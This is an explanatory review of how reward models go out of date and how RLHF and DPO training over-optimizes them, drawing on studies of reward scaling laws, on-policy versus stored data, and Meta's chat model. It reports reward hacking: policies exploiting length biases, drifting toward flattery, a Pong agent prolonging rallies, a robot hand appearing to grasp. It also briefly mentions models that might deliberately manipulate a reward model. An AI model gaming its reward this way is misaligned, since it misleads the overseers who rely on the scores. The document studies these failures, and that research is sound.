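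The older models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the math problems. The newer ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, solved 42% to 50%. The researchers kept only questions that appeared in both the older and newer data, so that neither set had harder questions. They showed each judge the two answers in both orders and counted it as correct only if it chose the right answer both times, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

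The researchers trained three base models with three methods on the older answers. In both math and MMLU-Pro, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer answers than on the older ones. The drop could reflect difficulty, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so they also trained judges on the newer answers and tested both kinds on the same newer pairs. On the math problems, the judges trained on newer answers were more accurate in every case. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for a 24-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO. An 8-billion-parameter judge gained 4.3 points with the same method, while judges trained only to imitate correct verdicts gained very little.

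Accuracy fell much less in the other direction. Judges trained on newer answers did about as well on older answers as judges trained on the older ones, and with DPO they sometimes did better. A plausible reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, and a judge that can catch those can also catch cruder ones. If so, human comparisons become less useful as models improve, because judging each new generation requires distinctions that judging the stored answers didn't.

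Singh and colleagues also updated old judges with one extra training pass over the newer answers. For two of the three judges they tested, this worked nearly as well as training a new judge from scratch on newer answers, which fits Meta's experience of adding batches. They also found that nearly all judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, even when the same models wrote the answers. New conversations could therefore account for part of the drop between Meta's batches.

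Applying these results to human preferences calls for caution. Unlike the correctness of a math answer, how engaging a reply is depends on who is asked. The newer group also included Llama 3.3 70B, while none of the older models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the experiment mixes the effects of newer and larger models. And ordinary reward models output a score without writing any reasoning. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that such models especially struggle with unfamiliar questions and formats, so their losses could be larger than those of Singh and colleagues' judges.

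An older experiment used ordinary reward models and human labels but changed the answers more crudely. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small English-trained reward model on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human labels.

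| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating only the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, over three times as much as translating only the posts. But a translated summary is a poor substitute for one from a newer model. Translation errors may also have blurred the differences that people originally judged, in which case some of the loss came from the translation rather than the reward model.

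These losses are at most about half of the 15-point loss at Meta. The tasks and measures differ too much to subtract one figure from another, but the gap makes it plausible that changes in Meta's product and its users' conversations added to the effect of newer answers.

LeVine and colleagues also checked whether the reward model became less confident as it became less accurate. A reward model that gives its choices a probability of 80% should be right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 points on the English data and 20.0 points with translated summaries.

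The researchers varied the change gradually by replacing, inserting or deleting random words. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when they altered a small share of the words, but when they altered most of them, confidence fell as well and the two matched again. If this carries over to real models, reward models are most overconfident about answers that are only somewhat unfamiliar, as the next generation's answers probably are.

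LeVine and colleagues tried to detect such answers from the scores alone, using a formula that treats a pair as unfamiliar when both of its scores are low. It rated a pair with translated summaries as less familiar than an ordinary pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is not accurate enough to decide which individual scores to trust. Only the gap between two scores has meaning, so there is little reason to expect their absolute level to identify unfamiliar answers reliably.

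### Explicit and implicit reward models

Because DPO defines the reward in terms of the policy, a developer can use the trained policy to score new answers. Researchers call a policy used this way an implicit reward model, and call a model with its own scoring layer an explicit reward model. Both can learn from the same old comparisons, but one might stay accurate longer as the models they score change.

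Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared them before the current generation of models. They trained three base models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. They then tested each reward model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

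| Reward model | Own dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The two models were equally accurate on familiar data. Both lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the other datasets, where prompts, answers and annotators all changed at once, and the implicit model lost about 3 points more than the other. An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this difference.

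Lin and colleagues then changed only the answers. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from various language models, labeled by GPT-4. For the test, they kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts but generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 label them. The implicit model was again less accurate. The difference also affected training. When they used each reward model to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO, the policy trained with the explicit model beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the one trained with the implicit model.

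*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to a reliance on exact wording. In the paper's simplest case, every answer is a single word and training leaves the network's internal representations fixed. If people prefer "Yes" to "No", DPO compares the log-probabilities of these two words and everything else in the calculation cancels, so training changes only the output weights for those words. The relative reward of "Sure" and "Nope" does not change, and the implicit model ranks them no better than chance.

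An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, h(x, y). After one training step on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes in proportion to

h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

If the network represents "Sure" and "Yes" similarly, the score of "Sure" rises too, even though the word never appeared in the dataset.

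With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original replies. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one phrase takes probability away from phrases that could replace it, which often mean the same thing.

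The effect was milder on realistic data. The researchers trained six base models on UltraFeedback and tested them on its held-out answers, on paraphrased or translated versions of those answers, and on math and code:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

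On reworded answers, the explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit models lost 4.4, but the explicit models had started higher and remained more accurate. An explicit reward model is therefore the better choice for scoring answers that present familiar content in new wording.

On math and code, the implicit models were instead almost 10 points more accurate. Razin and colleagues don't know why. When they trained on math and tested on general chat and code, both kinds had close to 50% accuracy. When users move on to new subjects, a developer can't count on either kind of reward model to carry the old preferences over.

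## What happens when a model is trained against an out-of-date reward model?

Accuracy tests like Meta's use a fixed set of answers, but training moves the policy toward answers the reward model overrates. Reward model errors that were rare in the test can therefore become common during training.

### How training amplifies a rare error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The starting policy writes answer 1 49% of the time, answer 2 49% of the time and answer 3 2% of the time. People would accept the three answers 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times this acceptance rate plus 0.4 times the score for a spurious feature. If only answer 3 has the feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

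When two of the starting policy's answers differ, this reward model scores the better one higher 92% of the time. But it gives its top score to the worst answer. The table shows how the best policy under the RLHF objective changes as the developer lowers β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

| Policy | Share of answer 3 | Average reward | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
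| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

The policy improves at first because it mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1. With a weaker penalty, it replaces answer 1 with answer 3, and the reward keeps rising while people accept fewer answers. At β = 0.02, the reward model incorrectly ranks nearly every pair of different answers the policy writes, although its scores have not changed.

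Real reward models contain errors like this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on training robots, reports that in a drawer task, one success detector responded at a higher rate to attempts with the wrong object than to successful attempts.

### Early evidence from games and summaries

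Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents' behavior and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against it, and new clips came from the agent's latest behavior.

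The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. This version generally received as many labels as the standard one, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A program produced the labels from the true score, so human error and changing tastes did not affect them. The agents still did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of shots.

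Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behavior changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, a beginner probably loses many points and wins few, so early clips would be more informative about losing than winning. Training on an Atari game took about a day, so even the oldest comparisons were recent, but they were out of date because the agent had changed so much.

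In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem when people judged a language model's outputs. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an earlier version of their reward model and KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

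The reward models also had a bias toward longer summaries that training could exploit. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then had other people and the reward models compare the originals with the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, both people and the largest reward model tested this way chose the edited version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still chose the edited version about three quarters of the time, but the reward model did so only about two thirds of the time.

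A scoring method can also become less accurate even if no model is trained against it. ROUGE is a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, but about 50% of the time on summaries from the RLHF policy. That policy was trained on a different reward, but its summaries had changed in ways that word overlap didn't capture.

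### How true quality rises and falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with their gold reward model as the judge. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it does change which answers come out. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is

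KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score, measured from a starting value of 0:

Best-of-n: d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Broadly, a determines how quickly the policy improves, and b determines how quickly further optimization erodes the gain.

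For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the slope a − 2bd reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) = 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 147 answers. The best of 10 answers would score 0.83 and the best of 60,000 only 0.66, because searching past the peak lowers the score. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000.

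For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. The gain is gone at a KL divergence of about 55, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

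Larger reward models postpone the decline. In reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for every reward-model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. If a larger reward model reduces b from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and rises from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones worked much better.

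Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for reusing a reward model on a stronger policy, which might be expected to exploit it sooner, but they tested only two sizes.

They also considered how much of the problem random error could cause. Suppose the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread. Raising the score by two points would then raise true quality by one point on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. The researchers therefore attribute the decline, and most of b, to answers outside the reward model's training data.

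Later studies found similar patterns with other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a substitute for true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score, an imperfect measure of the same quality, kept climbing to 72%.

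### What a gold reward model can show about people

Gao and colleagues' experiments show that a reward model can fail even when the judge is perfectly consistent. They also allow fair comparisons between reward models of different sizes, because the same judge scores every policy.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues can't show at what KL divergence people would start to dislike the answers. The gold reward model that supplied the labels and the smaller reward models trained on them may share blind spots that people don't have. Human labels can also differ from what the labelers want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labels themselves rewarded the wrong behavior, so a reward model could predict them perfectly and still teach it. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold for models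 that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

The setup is also more favorable than training with an old dataset, because the policy wrote the answers that the gold model compared. The curves therefore don't account for data that is already out of date when training begins.

### Version 12 of Meta's chat model

Nie and colleagues report what appears to be over-optimization in Meta's social chat model, a product with real users. Before releasing a new version, Meta measured how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt. Version 12, dated November 25, 2024, won 70.7% of these comparisons on user traffic, the highest rate of any version. It won only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from conversations with vendors and Meta staff.

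Meta then tested version 12 on randomly chosen users for a week. Engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the product, barely changed (+0.05%). Engagement depth, the amount of activity per active user, fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. The fall may have been small, but versions 11 and 13 raised depth by 18.2% and 19.4%.

The team concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. It also began treating a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. The 65% ceiling doesn't separate good versions from bad ones very well. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic, and version 14, released after the team adopted the ceiling, had 68.1%, yet both increased engagement substantially. Their win rates on internal traffic were lower, at 63.7% and 57.3%. The gap between the two kinds of traffic therefore better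 explains what was unusual about version 12, though a single failure is little evidence for any rule.

Nie and colleagues call the failure overfitting and say training pushed the policy into regions where the reward model had low confidence. Aging could also have contributed. An out-of-date reward model would have misjudged the policy's answers before this round of training began, whereas with overfitting alone it would have judged those answers fairly well and gone wrong only on the answers that training made common. New human comparisons of answers from before and after training could distinguish the two, but the team doesn't report such a test.

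It also doesn't say which reward model it used. The two most recent reward models before the release had training data up to October 18 and November 18, 2024. The October model did poorly on November's comparisons, so using it could have made a real difference.

Still, most of the evidence suggests overfitting. The team cites version 12 as one reason to stop optimizing directly for models that predict user behavior, such as whether someone will give a reply a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, so training on this signal could encourage flattery. New thumbs-up data would have the same bias. Versions 11 and 13 came from a similar cycle of data collection and training, so aging alone would not easily explain why only version 12 failed.

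Old data did hurt Meta's training in another experiment. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The experiment tested old prompts rather than old preference labels, but it shows that even prompts from a product's own recent history can be worse for training than current ones.

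A policy can also pick up bad habits from earlier messages in the conversation. Even with all emojis hidden from the reward model, the policy's average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps because it was copying the style of those messages. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would not have fixed this.

### What the KL penalty protects and what it costs

The usual defense against over-optimization is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty's strength, β, greatly affects how far the policy moves. Stiennon and colleagues trained one policy with β at 0.10 that reached a KL divergence of 3.8, and another with β at 0.05 that reached 19.0.

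Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty could therefore keep a policy near the peak of the curve, but it didn't make the peak higher. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty also limits improvement, because it applies to good and bad new answers alike. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a one in a million chance under the starting policy. Writing it every time would require a KL divergence of about 13.8. A policy limited to a divergence of 4 could write it only about a third of the time, even if the reward model were perfect.

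Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how the best limit depends on the amount of data. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average improvement can't exceed

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term inside the minimum is the limit set by the penalty. Raising K from 3.8 to 19 raises the maximum improvement from about 2.8 to 6.2 standard deviations, provided there is enough data. The second term is the limit set by the comparisons. Once K exceeds it, moving further can't raise the maximum, however cleverly the developer uses the data.

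Because p and M appear only as a product, making the comparisons less relevant affects this maximum in the same way as removing some of them. Suppose a dataset has 40,476 comparisons, as HelpSteer3 does, and p is 0.01. The useful KL limit is then about 6.7. If users' requests change so much that p falls to 0.001, the limit drops to 4.4, as it would if the developer lost 90% of the dataset. The maximum improvement falls proportionally less, from about 3.7 to 3.0 standard deviations. But a developer who keeps the old KL limit may do worse than this, since a real reward model can overrate answers it has no information about.

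To test how the peak depends on M, Aouad and colleagues labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, although for the smallest reward models log M itself fit almost as well. They approximated policy training with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting stored answers, and they have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

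Some developers also update the reference policy during training. Meta used a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints, so its penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it could eventually move. This leaves more room for improvement but also lets the policy move further from the old comparisons.

Whichever reference a developer chooses, they can't tell from the reward model's scores when to stop training, because the scores keep rising after true quality has peaked. Stiennon and colleagues found the decline in quality by asking labelers to judge the new summaries, and Meta found it by testing version 12 on users. A developer with only old comparisons can choose a cautious KL limit, but needs new judgments to find out whether it was too strict or too loose.

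## Is training directly on old comparisons worse than training on fresh ones?

DPO lets a developer train a model directly on stored comparisons, without a reward model. If the model already writes better answers than those in the dataset, this usually works less well than training on comparisons of the model's own recent answers. Stored answers can be better when they come from a stronger model, but the answers in an old dataset usually come from weaker ones.

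In most of this research, only the answers are fresh. The judgments come from a model, because having people label every new batch would be slow and expensive. The experiments therefore show how old answers affect training, but they show little about how old human judgments affect it.

### What DPO does with answers the model would never write

Suppose a current model answers a prompt well almost every time. Its developer has an old comparison between two clumsy answers, A and B, in which the annotator preferred B. The model would write each answer about once in a million attempts.

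The DPO loss depends only on how much the probabilities of A and B have changed since training began. Making B twice as likely and A half as likely lowers the loss, but making B ten times rarer and A forty times rarer lowers it by the same amount. Either way, the two answers remain a negligible share of what the model writes. The good answers don't appear in the loss, so training on this comparison does nothing to keep them likely. Song and colleagues' counterexample to DPO also relies on the loss not depending on answers missing from the comparisons.

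Unlikely answers still affect training as much as common ones. Each comparison changes the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) · (∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))

Here r̂(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) is the reward the policy implies for answer y, and ∇ gives the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. At the start of training, r̂ is zero for every answer, so the sigmoid is one half for every pair, however unlikely the answers are. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, an answer affects training only if the policy generates it, and it would hardly ever generate A or B.

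The changes can also be large. If people would choose B over A 88% of the time, the loss is lowest when training has raised B's probability relative to A's by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so small changes to each token's probability can add up to this. If A is 200 tokens long, making each of them about 10% less likely is enough. But the model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so making A's wording less likely also changes the probabilities of other answers, and the loss doesn't measure whether those changes are improvements.

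According to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), methods such as DPO widen the gap between the two answers, often by lowering the probability of both, and the lost probability moves to answers outside the dataset. The paper also points out that when both stored answers are worse than the model's own, DPO pushes one of them up, although the model would improve by avoiding both. If both are better than the model's own, DPO pushes one of them down.

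*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training step on the DPO loss leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer isn't in the data. That can be true only of an idealized policy in which training adjusts each answer separately. In a real network, training on other answers may make the missing answer more or less likely as a side effect. The theorem still shows that DPO has no direct way to promote a good answer that the dataset lacks.

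### The 2024 case for on-policy data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on old comparisons with training on fresh ones, using the same loss for both. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely. Before training, an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabeled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and arena chats.

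Some policies trained offline, directly on these stored comparisons. Others trained online, on new pairs of answers that they generated throughout training. A smaller preference model, trained on the same stored comparisons, labeled those pairs. The answers were therefore fresh, but everything these policies learned about quality still came from the stored comparisons.

At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally beat a fixed opponent more often. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, by the most on summaries and helpfulness. The researchers then tested several possible explanations.

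One possible explanation for the online policies' advantage was that they had seen a wider range of answers. To check this, Tang and colleagues saved every comparison from an online run and used them to train a new policy offline. Training on the comparisons in their original order reproduces the online run step by step. When the order was random, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on arena chats, where it came much closer to the online result.

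The prompts, answers and labels were the same in both orders, so most of the loss came from timing. A comparison between two answers helped most when the policy was close to writing those answers itself. But the data didn't have to be perfectly fresh, since performance stayed about the same with light shuffling and deteriorated only as the shuffling increased.

Another possible explanation was that the stored answers were too poor. The researchers replaced them with pairs written by the final online policies, which were very good, and had the gold model label the new pairs. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved slightly on its starting point but remained far worse than the policies that wrote them.

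Ranking ability didn't explain the gap either. The offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, those that ranked pairs more accurately didn't tend to write better answers. A developer who checks how well a DPO-trained model ranks old comparisons may therefore learn little about how well it writes.

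The researchers also found that the probability of the dataset's preferred answers fell during every kind of training, most clearly during offline training. The gap between online and offline training persisted with a different type of loss and with larger policies. Offline training did improve when it used answers close to those the starting policy would write, like the answers at the start of an online run.

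The policies had only 770 million parameters, and the setup favored stored data more than real reuse would. Before the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the starting policy on all the answers in the datasets, which made it more likely to produce answers like them. A new model trained on an old dataset often hasn't had this fine-tuning.

How much stale data hurts also depends on how often the model already writes good answers. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this with artificial tasks in which only an answer's length mattered. In one task, the shortest answers were best, and the starting model rarely wrote them. In another, the best answers were close to the average length, which the model already wrote often.

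They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and varied how many answers the policy wrote before each round of updates. Each update used 64 answers, so if the policy wrote 256 at once, the last of the four updates used answers written three updates earlier. Even this short delay slowed training when short answers were best, but it made no significant difference when average-length answers were best.

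The delay mattered more when the researchers also filled the preference data with unusually short answers, unlike the starting model's. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and general instructions, fresher answers again led to higher gold scores.

Tajwar and colleagues found an exception for algorithms that limit the influence of stale answers. PPO ignores an answer once its probability has changed too much, and reusing each answer for eight updates didn't hurt performance. A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its best answers, improved when it used each answer twice, but too much reuse could limit improvement by keeping the model too close to its older answers.

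These delays last a few updates, while a retained dataset may be years old. Still, the experiments suggest that old data should do the least harm on tasks where the model already does well and training only has to adjust its answers slightly, and the most harm where the model has to learn to write answers it now rarely produces.

Pan and colleagues also cite Xu and others (2024), who found that a mismatch between the training data and the starting model hurts DPO more than PPO. This fits the other results, but DPO and PPO differ in both the training method and the source of the answers. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, raise this objection to several earlier studies and design their own to avoid it.

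### When stored answers do as well or better

Li and Khashabi trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models with DPO, changing only the source of the answers. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback's mix of models. For the on-policy pairs, the model itself answered the same 60,000 prompts before training. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels.

The researchers measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against reference answers, with a correction for length. For the Llama 3.1 Instruct model, the two sources were nearly tied overall, with a win rate of 27.3% after training on its own answers and 27.9% after training on the stored ones. The results differed by task:

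| Task | Advantage of the model's own answers |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Math | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Recommendations | −3.3 points |

The model's own answers were more useful for tasks where an answer can be checked, while the stored answers were more useful where people can reasonably prefer different things. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's answers are more varied, since they come from many models. The researchers tried to get similar variety from a single model by asking it for different answers or making its output more random. This made the answers more varied but worse, and the models trained on them were also worse.

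The advantage on open-ended tasks is small and could be due to chance, since each category contains only part of the 805 prompts. The model generated all the on-policy answers before training, so they became somewhat stale as training went on. Generating new answers during training might have led to a larger gain.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence for off-policy data. A version of Mistral 7B that had received little training after its initial fine-tuning improved much more from DPO on answers by Qwen2.5 72B, a far stronger model, than from DPO on its own answers.

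The advantage disappeared with models that had already received extensive instruction training. Llama 3 8B Instruct had an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.9% after DPO on Qwen's answers and 48.1% after DPO on its own answers. Gemma 2 9B reached 65.8% with Qwen's answers and 68.4% with its own, but only 57.2% with answers from Athene 70B, another large model.

To see why better answers could make worse training data, Wang and colleagues measured how typical an answer y is of the model being trained. They used a weight from earlier research:

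w(x, y) = exp( average over tokens t of log( π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ) )

Here π(y_t) is the probability the model gives to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum runs over every possible next token v and equals the average probability of a token the model picks itself, so a weight near 1 means the answer looks like the model's own writing. Because the weight is an average per token, a gap compounds over a whole answer. At a weight of 0.54, a 200-token answer is about 10⁵³ times less probable than the model's typical writing.

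The researchers then had Qwen write only the first few tokens of each answer and let Gemma finish it:

| Who wrote the answers | Average reward | Weight | Gemma's win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Qwen, then Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

The reward model rated the combined answers almost as highly as Qwen's, and they were almost as typical of Gemma as Gemma's own answers. Training on them also produced the best model, which suggests that Qwen's answers were valuable but that their mismatch with Gemma had outweighed that value.

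### A test of which answers to use

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tried to predict whether stored or fresh answers would work better. They trained several models with DPO in two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's stored answers or the model's own in each round. PairRM, a small preference model, labeled both sets of answers.

Before a round, the researchers used PairRM to compare the model's own answers to each prompt with the stored ones. The table shows how often the model's own answers won, and how many percentage points the model then gained on AlpacaEval from training on each set.

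| Model | Own answers won | Gain from stored answers | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on stored answers | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Stored answers helped more when they were better than the model's own. Zephyr, a lightly trained version of Mistral 7B, learned enough from them in a single round to produce better answers than the stored ones. After that, most of what it could still gain came from training on its own answers.

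The prediction failed in one case. After a first round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons, yet a second round on stored answers improved it by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for fresh ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons after a correction for length. A developer who uses this test should therefore check that the judge isn't just rewarding longer answers.

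The researchers say a model benefits most from varied answers in the early stage of training and from good answers in the later stage. To support this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, less than half as much as UltraFeedback's. Once Zephyr had trained for a round on UltraFeedback, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback's.

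Answers from a stronger model are therefore not always better training data, even for a lightly trained model. Llama's answers at first improved Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did, while Wang and colleagues found that Qwen's answers greatly improved a model closely related to Zephyr. This may be because Qwen is much larger than Llama 3 8B, but the two teams also used different preference models to label the answers.

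### How good the preferred answer has to be

Pan and colleagues studied the effects of the preferred and rejected answers in a pair separately. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different pairings of these answers. Before this training, the model's AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7%.

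The quality of the preferred answer affected the win rate more than the choice of rejected answer. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, the win rate rose from 25.8% with the second-worst answer as the preferred one to 36.5% with the best. When the preferred answer was always the best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected. Widening the gap between two answers without improving the preferred one added at most 1.4 points.

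The paper offers a formula for this asymmetry. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers, and the two answers in each pair are independent of each other, then the policy that minimizes the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting policy, so that π_l equals π₀. The formula then reduces to π_w, and the best policy under DPO writes exactly the kind of answers the dataset marks as preferred. It can't do better than those answers, however many comparisons the developer has.

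Keeping an old dataset's preferred answers and replacing only the rejected ones with the current model's output can be a bad way to refresh it. Pan and colleagues show that when β is small, training on such pairs is approximately the same as training the model to imitate the preferred answers. In their experiment on UltraFeedback, DPO with new rejected answers had a win rate of 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from plain imitation. The preferred answers in that experiment were good, but if they came from a weaker model than the one being trained, this method would teach the newer model to write like the older one, and many of the new labels would be wrong.

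### Stronger and weaker sources

Off-policy answers can come from models stronger or weaker than the one being trained, and this difference is important. UltraFeedback's answers come from models as capable as GPT-4, though some come from small 7-billion-parameter models. Most of the models the researchers trained on these answers had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a much stronger model to write their off-policy answers.

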